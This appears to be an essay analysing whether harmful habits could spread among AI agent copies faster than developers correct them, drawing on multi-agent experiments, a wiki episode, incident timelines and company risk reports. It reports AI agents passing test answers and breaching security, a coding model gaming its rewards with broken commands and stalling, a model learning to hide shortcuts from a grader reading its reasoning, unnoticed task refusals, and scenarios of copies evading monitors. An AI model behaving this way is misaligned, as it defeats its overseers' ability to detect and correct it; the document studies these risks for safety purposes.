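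In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) notes that companies rush to update chatbots that encourage suicide or urge a journalist to leave his wife. Misbehaviour therefore makes a system less likely to have successors.

Boudry and Friederich add that AI developers borrow freely from one another, which tangles the lines of descent and weakens natural selection. Such horizontal transmission may make a process less like biological evolution, but it supports the present argument, because in gene–culture models it is what allows a harmful habit to spread faster than genetic selection can respond. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge elsewhere that customs people copy without reflection can work against their interests, as addictions and superstitions do.

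The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *PNAS* in 2026 that domestication offers false reassurance about AI. Breeding cattle for milk and wheat for grain did not make the breeder's job harder, but developers select AI for intelligence, which may help it escape control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, adds that when control of reproduction is imperfect, selection most strongly favors whatever evades that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

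Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. He does accept the point about resistance for AI that copies itself in the wild, where he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, but he doubts that the attackers would ever win outright. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even fully controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and may never see a rare but catastrophic failure.

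Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) shows how both sides could be right. In its model, people limit the copying of AI systems that they judge to be self-directed. A self-directed system can avoid this limit by pretending to be aligned or by copying itself outside the channels that people control, but either strategy slows its growth. The type with the fastest net growth wins. Domestication should then work as long as pretence and escape slow growth enough, and developers can increase that slowdown.

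### Selection among models and selection among notes

A more direct objection to step 3 is that selection during deployment is too weak and too benign to matter. Training repeatedly scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights, whereas most outputs in deployment don't change the model at all. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that once a language model is in use, its future copying does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. By contrast, a moth whose wing markings fool birds leaves more offspring.

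This is right about models, but the argument is about what spreads among them, such as a note in a memory bank. A note can have successors if later copies of the model retrieve it, act on it and write similar notes. It could spread through a million copies without leading the developer to run any more of them, just as the costly habit spread although it reduced family size.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the kind of selection involved. An agent searching its memory is usually trying to finish a task, so it tends to reuse notes that help. Users also stop using agents that misbehave. Most of what spreads may therefore be useful, such as a better way to search a file. But harmful habits can spread along with useful ones, as Boyd and Richerson found for people who copy successful individuals. For example, a note on how to pass a test could also lead copies of the agent to treat cheating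 as acceptable.

Müller and his co-authors point out that platforms may select for engagement or for getting past filters after the developer has selected for good behaviour. Boudry answers that people are still doing the selecting, even if their aims are bad. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, who predicted selfish AI, but it doesn't help a developer who has to correct the result. A value that grows at a given rate is equally hard to remove whether or not people promoted it.

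If selection among notes is weak, *r* is small. A value that takes 60 days to double would die out under monthly corrections that each removed only 30 per cent of it. Experimenters can estimate *r* by planting a value in one agent, counting how many others take it up, and checking whether they still hold it after the original note is gone.

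## Controlled experiments with groups of AI agents

The growth rates in the model of retraining were guesses, and laboratory experiments with groups of agents have not yet measured them. The experiments do test whether agents pass habits to one another, whether values spread the same way, and whether a group can reach an outcome its members would not reach alone.

### Some models talk and others don't

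In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) measured how readily different models message one another unasked, after several incidents in which agents had begun doing so. They ran five copies of one model in separate workspaces. Each copy had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, could test each function at only eight points, and was scored only on its own predictions. One sentence in the prompt announced a message board, but the prompt did not mention other agents or ask anyone to post. All five copies unknowingly had the same functions, so a group that pooled its results would have 40 observations of each function instead of eight.

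The team ran 13 models ten times each. A score of about 0.5 is what a copy gets for always predicting the average, and 1 is perfect. These seven models show the range:

| Model | Messages per run | Score without the board | Change with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.5 | 0.63 | +0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27.7 | 0.65 | +0.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.4 | 0.68 | +0.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
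| Grok 4.7 | 6.9 | 0.60 | +0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.62 | +0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

Agents can post information without passing it on to others. Most Fable copies looked at an empty board, solved the problem alone and posted a summary when they finished. When they had 16 or more test points per function, no other copy read any of their posts. Argon copies, by contrast, started talking before they had used up their test points. In one run, a copy asked the others to hold back while it worked out which inputs mattered, and they then divided up the remaining tests.

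Theories of human social learning predict that people copy more when it is harder to learn alone. Terra, an older OpenAI model, and Fable fitted this prediction, posting more when test points were scarce. Sol and Astra posted most when they had a moderate number of test points. Conversations continued when they were useful. With 16 test points, Sol groups wrote about 32 messages per run after first reading someone else's post if they shared all their functions, and about eight if they shared none. This supports the view that most of what spreads among working agents will be what helps with the task.

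In a further experiment, the team removed the board and left a note in a shared folder, in which an invented "Agent 006" asked for data. The prompt told copies to explore their whole workspace, so they were likely to find the note. Sol and Astra copies wrote replies in every run with four or eight test points. Of 150 copies of Luna, a weaker OpenAI model, 149 found the note and none replied. Some Fable copies reasoned that the request was irrelevant or might not be trustworthy. When the folder was empty, no copies started a conversation.

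Models therefore differ greatly in how easily a stranger's note can recruit them. If training explains much of this difference, developers may have more control over the growth rate *r* than the argument about slow retraining assumes. But the copies exchanged data and advice about curve-fitting, not values, and each run started fresh, so habits could not build up from one group to the next.

### Names that outlast the agents

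In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) had three agents work together for 100 cycles. The agents forgot everything at the end of each cycle. Only their messages and a shared text store carried over, and both decayed. Letters and digits began to turn into nonsense after about three cycles, and the system deleted each entry after about 16. The agents' instructions were to be curious and creative, to explore and play, and to continue their work.

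The agents invented fictional places and characters, and some of the names lasted for almost the whole run. Jones and Hauert looked for terms that appeared at least ten times over 20 cycles or more, with no gap longer than ten cycles. They set aside terms that turned up in more than one of the ten runs, which the models might simply be fond of. That left names such as "Ghost-Orchard" and "Aura-Polis". A single record could not have carried a name that far, so later agents must have kept copying it into fresh text. (The labels on entries did not decay, which made some names easier to keep.)

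This experiment counts against Alex Mallen's suggestion that developers regularly delete agents' memories. The system deleted every record on a rolling schedule, but the names survived because agents rewrote them in time. Emptying the whole store at once would have worked better, since the agents themselves remembered nothing. However, the agents had instructions to continue their work, so preserving old material was part of their task. Jones and Hauert also ran no version without decay, so they can't say whether the decay itself made agents more diligent about rewriting.

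Habits can also appear without anyone introducing them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 copies of a model play a naming game in random pairs. Each player picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five games and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by round 15. Groups of 200 agreed on a letter at a similar speed.

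Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when individual copies had no initial preference. In 10,000 trials, copies of Llama 3.1 that had not yet played chose M over Q 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By the third game, they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time. Testing new copies individually would not have revealed this bias, because it emerged from how copies reacted to failure. Copies that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M in 85 per cent of cases. Those that had tried Q and then M, and failed both times, went back to Q in only 45 per cent.

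Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always used a different letter from the rest. Depending on the model and the letter, the share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. A developer could likewise try to undo a bad habit in a group by planting agents that refuse to adopt it. This may be harder than changing a letter, because agents that are trying to match letters have no reason to defend the old one.

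Letters are also easy to copy correctly, whereas longer messages change as agents retell them. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news story through chains of 100 Gemini 3 Flash copies, asking each to share the important parts with the next. On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts they tracked reached the end. Nearly all the loss came in the first 20 steps, at about 5 per cent of the remaining facts per step. After that, the text barely changed. Hedges and quotations tended to disappear early. In other chains, texts that began very confident or very emotional drifted towards the same calm, analytical tone.

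This suggests that training affects a message at every retelling, not only when the developer makes a correction, because each copy rewrites the message using the same trained weights. The simple model of retraining leaves this out. An impassioned note about the treatment of AI might lose its passion within a few retellings, but a value that suits the model's default style could last indefinitely. Copies that quote a file word for word don't alter it at all. The copies in these chains only relayed a text and never had to act on it.

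### Do values move?

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, set out to test whether values change through conversation. They created about 1,200 simulated people based on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. A prompt gave each one a background and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival and security to concern with self-expression. Each then held about six conversations with simulated people from other cultures, on subjects such as the retirement age, and kept summaries of the conversations. Another model judged which values the simulated people expressed.

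Many of the simulated people never expressed their assigned values. In their first two conversations, 56 per cent failed the stricter test with GPT-4o, 55 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68 per cent with a small Gemma model. Between 48 and 63 per cent failed a looser test that also accepted a balanced position. Only 2 to 6 per cent shifted later under the strict test.

The prompts assigned traditional, survival-minded values to 10 per cent of the simulated people, but between 18 and 39 per cent held them at the end, depending on the model. Most of the mismatch between assigned and final values was there before conversation had much chance to change anyone, because the prompts had not produced the intended values. In a smaller trial with 82 simulated people, Atif and colleagues removed the personal backgrounds and kept only the values, and the share that GPT-4o portrayed correctly rose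 from 44 to 71 per cent.

The low rate of later change is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because it comes from comparing a person's first two conversations with their whole record. That record includes those two conversations, so a late change of mind would be diluted. The measure also doesn't show whether people moved towards the views of those they talked to, which would have to happen for views to spread. Finally, a role assigned by a prompt may behave quite differently from a value a model acquired in training.

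Other researchers have tested whether a model continues misconduct that it finds in its own context. Jordan Taylor built a small test of this, and the UK's AI Security Institute extended it to the sabotage of AI research. The testers write a false record of an agent misbehaving in its work, present it to a model as the model's own past, and check whether the model continues the misconduct or admits it. In early results, leading models sometimes continued it.

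Asking a model to continue a fake history of misconduct resembles an ordinary handover, in which one copy takes over another's half-finished job. But models can sometimes tell that the history is fake, and a model that continues it may only be playing along. The tests also stop after one handover. If copies are short-lived, misconduct spreads only when each affected copy passes it on to more than one successor on average, and a test with a single successor can't show whether this happens.

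### Following the majority

A group can keep an opinion even when each of its members would choose differently alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 copies of an AI model, each assigned one of two opinions. At every step, a program picked a copy at random, showed it a list of the other 49 opinions and asked which side it supported. The copy had no memory and was not shown its own previous answer. The team repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs.

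One formula fitted almost all of the results. The probability that a copy chooses the first opinion is

½(1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]).

Here *m* is the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, *β* is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own bias towards the first opinion. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. A copy that sees an evenly divided list picks the favoured opinion 69 per cent of the time, and a group that starts evenly divided ends up almost unanimously in favour. But if nearly all copies start with the other opinion, the formula predicts that a large group will stay there, with about 94 per cent holding that opinion. The favoured opinion can take over only if more than about 28 per cent of copies already hold it. If *h* rises to 0.3, a copy that sees an even split picks the favoured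 opinion 77 per cent of the time, and the group always moves to that opinion, however it was divided at the start.

By this test, a group could get stuck on the less favoured side for more than 60 per cent of opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, and for about 30 per cent with GPT-5 Mini. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, evenly divided Gemma groups always moved towards self-identification. When 90 per cent of agents started out favouring biological sex, almost every group stayed on that side. Adding 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their answer, could also move a group to that side, and the group stayed there after they were removed. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma's leaning was so strong that even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

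De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state "misalignment", meaning only that a group has settled on a position its model usually leans against. This can be harmless, as when a group settles against its model's preference between cats and dogs. If the model's usual leaning were dangerous, following a sensible majority would be an improvement.

In the simple model of retraining, ten copies in a million that held a value could multiply, but under this kind of conformity they would die out unless the model already leaned strongly their way. Testers could detect such a leaning by showing one copy an evenly divided list. Once an opinion has taken over, replacing the copies does not remove it. Every answer in the experiment already came from a copy with no memory, and the opinion persisted in the list that each copy read. A developer would have to edit the list or train the model to conform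 less. In the example with *h* at 0.2, changing about a quarter of the entries would tip the group back.

A change in values may also harm a group long before it reaches every member. In *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 25 GPT-4o agents shared out work and resources in a simulated community, and any that ran out of resources died. The population soon collapsed when prompts removed benevolence from all the agents, but the outcome changed abruptly when only about a quarter lacked it. Prompts that emphasised power also kept the population down, with the abrupt change coming when around three-quarters of the agents received them. The agents did not pass these values to one another, so the experiment tests how much a value matters at a given frequency but not how it spreads.

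### Worse behaviour without any spread

Groups can also behave badly when no harmful habit is spreading. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with organisations of copies in roles such as manager, analyst and intern. Ten of the 12 tasks were consultancy projects based on cases in which US regulators had penalised companies, and the other two were programming tasks. One consultancy project was to work out how a bank could earn more from poor and minority borrowers.

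The organisations achieved better business results than single copies but behaved less ethically. Their consultancy proposals scored 2.92 points lower on average on a seven-point ethics scale based on the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single copies refused the work more often, and refusals scored highly, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Because a model assigned these scores, the team also asked people to rate 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations 0.38 and the single copies 0.72. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was an ethics specialist.

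The transcripts suggest that division of labour was to blame. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, left ethics to others. When an agent raised concerns by email, its colleagues ignored it and then stopped writing to it. In one run of a programming task, an agent wrote that the team's news recommender would limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked misinformation first. False stories made up 88 per cent of the top 50 stories, compared with 20 per cent in the matching run by a single copy.

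Not every model showed the gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in an organisation, and GPT-5 Mini agents often couldn't format their emails correctly, which made their organisations less effective.

This kind of failure needs a different remedy than the spread of a value between agents does. Correcting the copies more often won't help if the failure starts anew each time a manager splits up a job, but giving one agent responsibility for the whole task might.

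### Spread against retraining

Shen and colleagues came closest to testing a correction by the developer, because they repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap between single copies and organisations shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks, and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a task about treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In the news task, single copies and organisations both improved by 0.21, so the gap of 0.14 remained. A better model can therefore nearly remove a group failure in some tasks and leave it unchanged in others. But Opus 4.5 was a new model, not Opus 4.1 retrained to fix this fault, and its organisations started with clean files, so they inherited nothing that a correction would have had to overcome.

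| Study | What agents passed on | How fast | Did it outlast the agents? | Correction tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichhorn and colleagues | Data, plans and advice | Within one task | No, each run began afresh | None |
| Jones and Hauert | Invented names | From one cycle to the next | Yes, some for nearly 100 cycles | Only the gradual loss of records |
| Ashery and colleagues | A choice of letter | Whole group by round 15 | It outlasted their memories, but the agents stayed | Agents committed to another letter |
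| Ghafouri and Ferrara | A news story | One retelling per step | Yes, about a third of the facts | None |
| Atif and colleagues | Possibly values | 2–6% shifted over about six conversations | Not tested | None |
| De Marzo and colleagues | An opinion on a list | No general rate | Yes, every answer came from a fresh copy | Stubborn agents on the opposite side |
| Zhang and colleagues | No values, since prompts set them | Not applicable | Not tested | None |
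| Shen and colleagues | Work and messages, but no planted habit | Not applicable | Not tested | A newer model |

None of these studies let a value spread among agents while a developer retrained the model at intervals. They therefore can't show whether retraining would correct the value faster than it spread, or how often the developer would have to retrain the model to achieve that. Most also used models that were well behind the best by late 2026. This may matter because De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models tended to follow the majority more closely.

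The missing experiment looks feasible with open-weight models, which outsiders can retrain. Researchers could plant a value in several groups of agents, check that it had taken hold, and then retrain the model in some groups, clear the shared notes in others, do both in a third set and leave the rest alone. Repeating this at different intervals would show how fast the value returned after each kind of correction. If it returned as quickly after retraining as in the groups left alone, researchers would need to fix the notes. If it didn't return at all, even with the notes still in place, retraining would have made the agents resistant to it.

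## Records of deployed AI systems and how fast developers responded

In the spring of 2026, AI agents began leaving notes for one another on a website not built for them. The server logs record what they wrote and when, so they show how habits pass between deployed copies. The best evidence for the other half of the comparison, how long a company takes to notice a fault and change its system, comes from developers' own accounts of quite different failures.

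### Notes on a public wiki

Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing made about 15,000 edits to a few small German wikis, which any visitor can change. The tests used timed questions that required figures from public statistics websites. Each agent answered a question, usually waited ten to ninety minutes, and then received a variation of it, five or six times in all. Agents that had reached the fourth question wrote the earlier questions and answers on the wikis so that agents still on the second could prepare. Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate, and none remembered anything after its test ended.

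Four independent researchers published the logs on 4 September with the help of the wiki's operator. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia then analysed the 1,201 usernames that had written at least once on a page about the test questions (*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, 2026). They left out hundreds of others that only posted links, though including them hardly changed the results. The median username was active for two hours, about the length of one test, and 505 of the 1,201 first appeared on 16 June. One wave of agents could pass things on to the next only through the wiki's pages.

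When a newcomer chose where to write, what to call itself and how to word its note, its chance of choosing an option was close to that option's share of what it could see. The wiki had no index, only a list of the latest edits. If a page filled a fifth of the last 100 entries, newcomers chose it about a fifth of the time. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier authors, one with ten entries in the list was about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as one with a single entry. Once a page had a few authors, additional authors made no difference.

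The agents built their usernames from pieces such as Agent, Helper and Scout. The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces, but only 256 different ones. About two of the five most popular pieces changed from one day to the next. Watcher was common on 17 June and Scout on 20 June. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model in which each newcomer copies pieces at random from the last 30 names and invents a new piece 7 per cent of the time. The model produces 252 different pieces, and nothing in it makes one piece better than another. Researchers have used the same model to describe changing fashions in baby names.

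The wording of the notes shows how much came from copying and how much from training. De Marzo and colleagues followed 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question, or "confirmed" with and without capitals. If *ρ* is the share of form A among the examples an agent can see, the probability that it writes A is

*P*(A) = *μ*A + (1 − *μ*A − *μ*B)*ρ*.

*μ*A is the chance that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and *μ*B is the reverse. The two add up to 0.09 on average for terms that the agents coined on the wiki, so nearly every use was a copy. They add up to 0.28 for typing habits, such as capitalization and number formats, because agents often wrote as they would have anyway.

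Suppose that each wave of agents reads only the previous wave's notes. A coined term that starts above its long-run share loses 9 per cent of the excess in each wave, so 39 per cent of the excess remains after ten waves. A typing habit loses 28 per cent in each wave, which leaves 4 per cent. Training therefore pulls the group back each time an agent copies something, but only where training gave the model a preference. Retold news stories drifted towards a model's usual tone in much the same way in the laboratory.

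Proportional copying also doesn't increase a form's expected share. If a tenth of the visible notes use a form, about a tenth of newcomers adopt it. In the correction-interval model, by contrast, an unwanted value doubles every few days. A value would have needed some extra advantage to grow like that on the wiki. For example, it might have made its holders write more notes than other agents, so that their notes made up a larger share of what newcomers saw.

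The rule makes a group easy to steer. On a quiet day, one edit could make up much of what the next agents read. When the page an agent was writing on favoured one form and recent notes elsewhere favoured another, the agent followed the page 72 per cent of the time. De Marzo and colleagues think this is the most serious part of their result, because anyone who writes first can set a convention without any access to the model.

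These were conventions, and the analysis doesn't show that values spread. An agent can write "R4" because the last one did without sharing any of its aims. The closest thing to a spreading value is passing on answers, which presumably defeated the purpose of the test. Newcomers may have copied this from others, or many agents facing the same deadline may have started doing it independently. The logs can't show which happened, because they contain only agents that decided to write, they don't record what each agent read, and an agent could change its username halfway through.

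The median page of notes survived for about fifteen days, 180 times the two hours for which a typical username was active. If that active period counts as one generation, the human equivalent is about 5,000 years, at 28 years per generation. The moderator of the wiki, a volunteer site, eventually deleted almost all the pages, but only 292 of 4,024 had been deleted when the agents stopped on 22 June. The clean-up therefore came too late to interrupt the copying, and it did not change the agents themselves.

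OpenAI reported on 26 August that its agents had been leaving notes on outside sites since May. The wiki logs don't show when the company first noticed or why the edits ended, so they can't be used to measure how long it took to correct the behavior. Agents from the same testing system also breached security at the AI company Hugging Face in July. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) links the breach to earlier communication among the agents.

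### Faults that reached every copy at once

Developers have given precise timelines mainly for faults they introduced themselves. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon found that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, a tendency known as sycophancy. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was complete about four days after the release.

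That May, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which traced the fault to training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreement to good advice. Some testers had felt before the release that the model seemed slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, so it released the model.

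Every copy of the model had the habit of flattery from the moment it received the new weights, and none learned it from another copy. This made the case easy for OpenAI, because hundreds of millions of users could see the fault and the company had a recent version without it. A value that spread through private notes would be harder to correct, because few people would see it and the earlier version of the model might pick it up from the same notes.

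Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a more complicated case. According to xAI, a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025 brought back old instructions by mistake. They told Grok's account on the social network X to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to worry about offending people. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off its replies on the afternoon of 8 July, and on 12 July it apologised and turned them back on with new instructions. (The day before the faulty change, xAI had also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. It removed that line on 8 July.)

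Alex Mallen counts this as an example of a trait spreading during deployment. xAI's account mostly supports a simpler explanation, that one faulty instruction affected every copy at once. Both could be true, because an instruction to match other posts makes each copy more likely to repeat what is already in the thread, including earlier posts by Grok. If spread mattered, Grok should have used the name more often in threads that already contained it than in similar threads that didn't. The total number of posts using the name can't show whether this happened.

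A clearer example of text outlasting a correction came a week later. xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes and posts about MechaHitler, and sometimes gave a Hitler-related answer. xAI announced on 15 July that it had changed the prompt to stop this. The old instructions had been gone for a week by then, but the posts were still online. Although it was mostly people who spread the joke, and a surname is not a value, the new model still picked up from public text something that xAI had already removed from the system.

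Developers can undo their own decisions even faster. In June 2026, Anthropic planned to limit Claude Fable 5's usefulness for developing rival AI models without telling the user, and expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It reversed the plan within 48 hours, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. People could notice the limits immediately because Anthropic had announced them itself.

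In another case from 2026, Claude agents refused parts of a task without their human operators realising, according to a report Webull carried in August. A manual review found the refusals three days later. The task was part of Anthropic's research on misalignment, so the refusals may have reflected good intentions, but a harmful habit would have gone unnoticed for just as long.

| Episode | Where the behaviour came from | Time before somebody acted or noticed | First response |
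|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Retraining on users' ratings | About 2 days | New prompt, then a rollback |
| Grok's posts on X, July 2025 | Old instructions restored by mistake | About 16 hours | Replies switched off |
| Grok 4's surname, July 2025 | Text on the web | Up to 6 days after release | New prompt |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | A deliberate decision | Less than 48 hours | Plan reversed |
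| Claude agents' refusals, 2026 | The agents' own choices | 3 days | Manual review |

Developers corrected none of these faults by retraining. Changing a prompt or rolling back a model is much quicker, but a new prompt leaves the model's learned tendencies in place, and a rollback helps only if the earlier version behaved better.

### How fast retraining has become

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has retrained the tool's code-writing model, Composer, from live use in a cycle of about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor described the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. RL, or reinforcement learning, trains a model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others.

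Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from people using the current version of its model. It turns their reactions, such as whether they keep the model's changes to their code, into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version, and releases it if it is not noticeably worse. Cursor updated an earlier model, which suggests the programmer's next edit, even faster, taking only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step.

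In the correction-interval model, a developer who acts every five hours can stop the spread of a value whose holders double in number every two days by removing it from about 7 per cent of them each time. This works only if the updates counteract the value, and Cursor's updates reinforce whatever behaviour users seem to favour, based on their reactions. If users like the results of a bad habit, or never see it, frequent updates may leave it unchanged or strengthen it.

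Composer has learned bad habits from the five-hour cycle. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model gave an invalid command to a tool, such as the one that reads files. The model learned to give broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. It would have edited less and less if Cursor had not changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long either habit lasted, but more training with the old rewards would have made both worse.

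They do argue that live use helps expose such cheating, because real users complain when a model doesn't do its job. That argument is convincing for code that fails, but less so for flattery, which users had rewarded in GPT-4o's case. Training on live use also gives habits a new way to spread, since a habit that begins in a few conversations and that users respond well to can enter the weights and reach every copy within hours.

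The cycle may slow down as agents take on longer jobs. Users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often, and to get clearer feedback on finished work. Agents would also have more time to exchange notes between corrections.

The largest developers release models less often, but much more often than they used to. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reports that Google unveiled Gemini 4 on 30 September 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every 16 days. If each release were a correction, it would have to remove a value from about two-thirds of its holders to stop the value from spreading, assuming the number of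 holders doubled every ten days.

The time between releases doesn't measure how quickly a developer corrects faults. Google's four models were different products, and a developer may begin work on a model months before releasing it. Customers can also keep using an older model after a new one comes out. A company could release a model every two weeks and still take six months to fix a particular fault in all of them.

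Problems in the training process can take weeks to fix. After security incidents that it disclosed on 30 July 2026, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It built a monitor for this training, designed so that the models would not learn to evade it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that most of the training had resumed but some was still waiting for manual review or a better monitor.

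### A correction that hid the behaviour

Google has published figures on what can happen without that precaution. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misbehaviour. In one training run, Google accidentally gave the system that graded the model access to this reasoning. The model could then lose marks for mentioning a shortcut (a way of scoring well without doing the task properly) as well as for taking one.

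Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

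A developer who counted only mentions of shortcuts would have thought that training had removed most of the problem, when the problem had grown. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, as their signs in the solutions did, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. The correction-interval model assumes that the developer knows what fraction of a value each correction removes. Here, counting mentions would have put that fraction at 61 per cent, when it was actually negative.

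The grading probably caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a similar Google run where the grader could not see the reasoning. However, the experiment was small and did not produce Gemini 4 Argon or any other released model. It also involved one model learning from its grades rather than copies learning from one another. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

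If a correction teaches a model to hide a habit, repeating the correction every five hours instead of every month will teach the model to hide it sooner. It may be better to correct a model less often and keep at least one source of evidence, such as its written reasoning, out of the training.

### What company risk reports say about spread

Large AI companies now publish reports on the dangers of their own models, and Anthropic's have discussed in the most detail how misalignment could spread between copies of a model. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview considers what would happen if one copy came across something that made it misaligned and tried to pass this on. The copy could put messages in shared code, write to employees or ask users to post text for it. Monitoring software or employees read much of this text, and Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to encode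 its messages in a way that monitors couldn't decipher.

Anthropic concluded from this that somebody would probably notice if a large piece of harmful information reached hundreds of copies over a few days. It also expected early attempts to fail in ways that revealed them. It said this would help protect against attacks that take days and damage that people can repair, but acknowledged that quick, irreversible actions need other safeguards.

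The argument depends heavily on how fast the information spreads. If the eight doublings from one copy to 256 take four days, another four days at the same rate would bring the number to about 65,000, so responding a few days late would matter a great deal. Anthropic could measure its own delay by planting a harmless phrase in one agent's notes and recording how many copies had repeated it before anyone reported it.

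Anthropic was less confident about the open internet, where it does less monitoring. It considered the risk there low because few people had access to Mythos Preview and because anything that spread back into the company would face the same monitoring as before. The wiki edits began the following month. They came from another company's agents, so they don't refute Anthropic's claim about its own systems. But although the notes were mostly in plain language on public pages, that did not ensure that the right people read them, and hundreds of agents were using them within days.

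Mallen reviewed several companies' reports in May 2026 and credited only the Mythos report with discussing this kind of spread. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave more evidence about monitoring but did not discuss such spread, and neither did Meta's report on its Muse Spark model. Anthropic had raised the subject earlier in its February *Risk Report* (2026) and its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which both have a section with the same title as the one in the Mythos report.

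Mallen agreed that the risk from Mythos Preview was low, mainly because the model was bad at carrying out long plans in secret. But this reason weakens as models improve. A lack of earlier attempts would not be very reassuring either, since a more capable model might wait until it had a good chance of success. Mallen also complained that Anthropic's overall assessment of the model didn't use the section on spread and effectively assumed that the model would keep the motives it had at release. Mallen suggested treating spread as a separate route to disaster and assessing how stable a model's motives are over a whole deployment.

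Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a long section on misalignment, but none of the section's headings mentions spread between copies. The report distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears in many situations and should show up in tests, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in unusual ones. A value that spread through notes could begin in one unusual situation, where tests would probably miss it, and then become pervasive without any change to the weights. Showing that both types are unlikely at release is therefore not quite enough, unless there is also a reason to think that context-dependent misalignment won't become pervasive.

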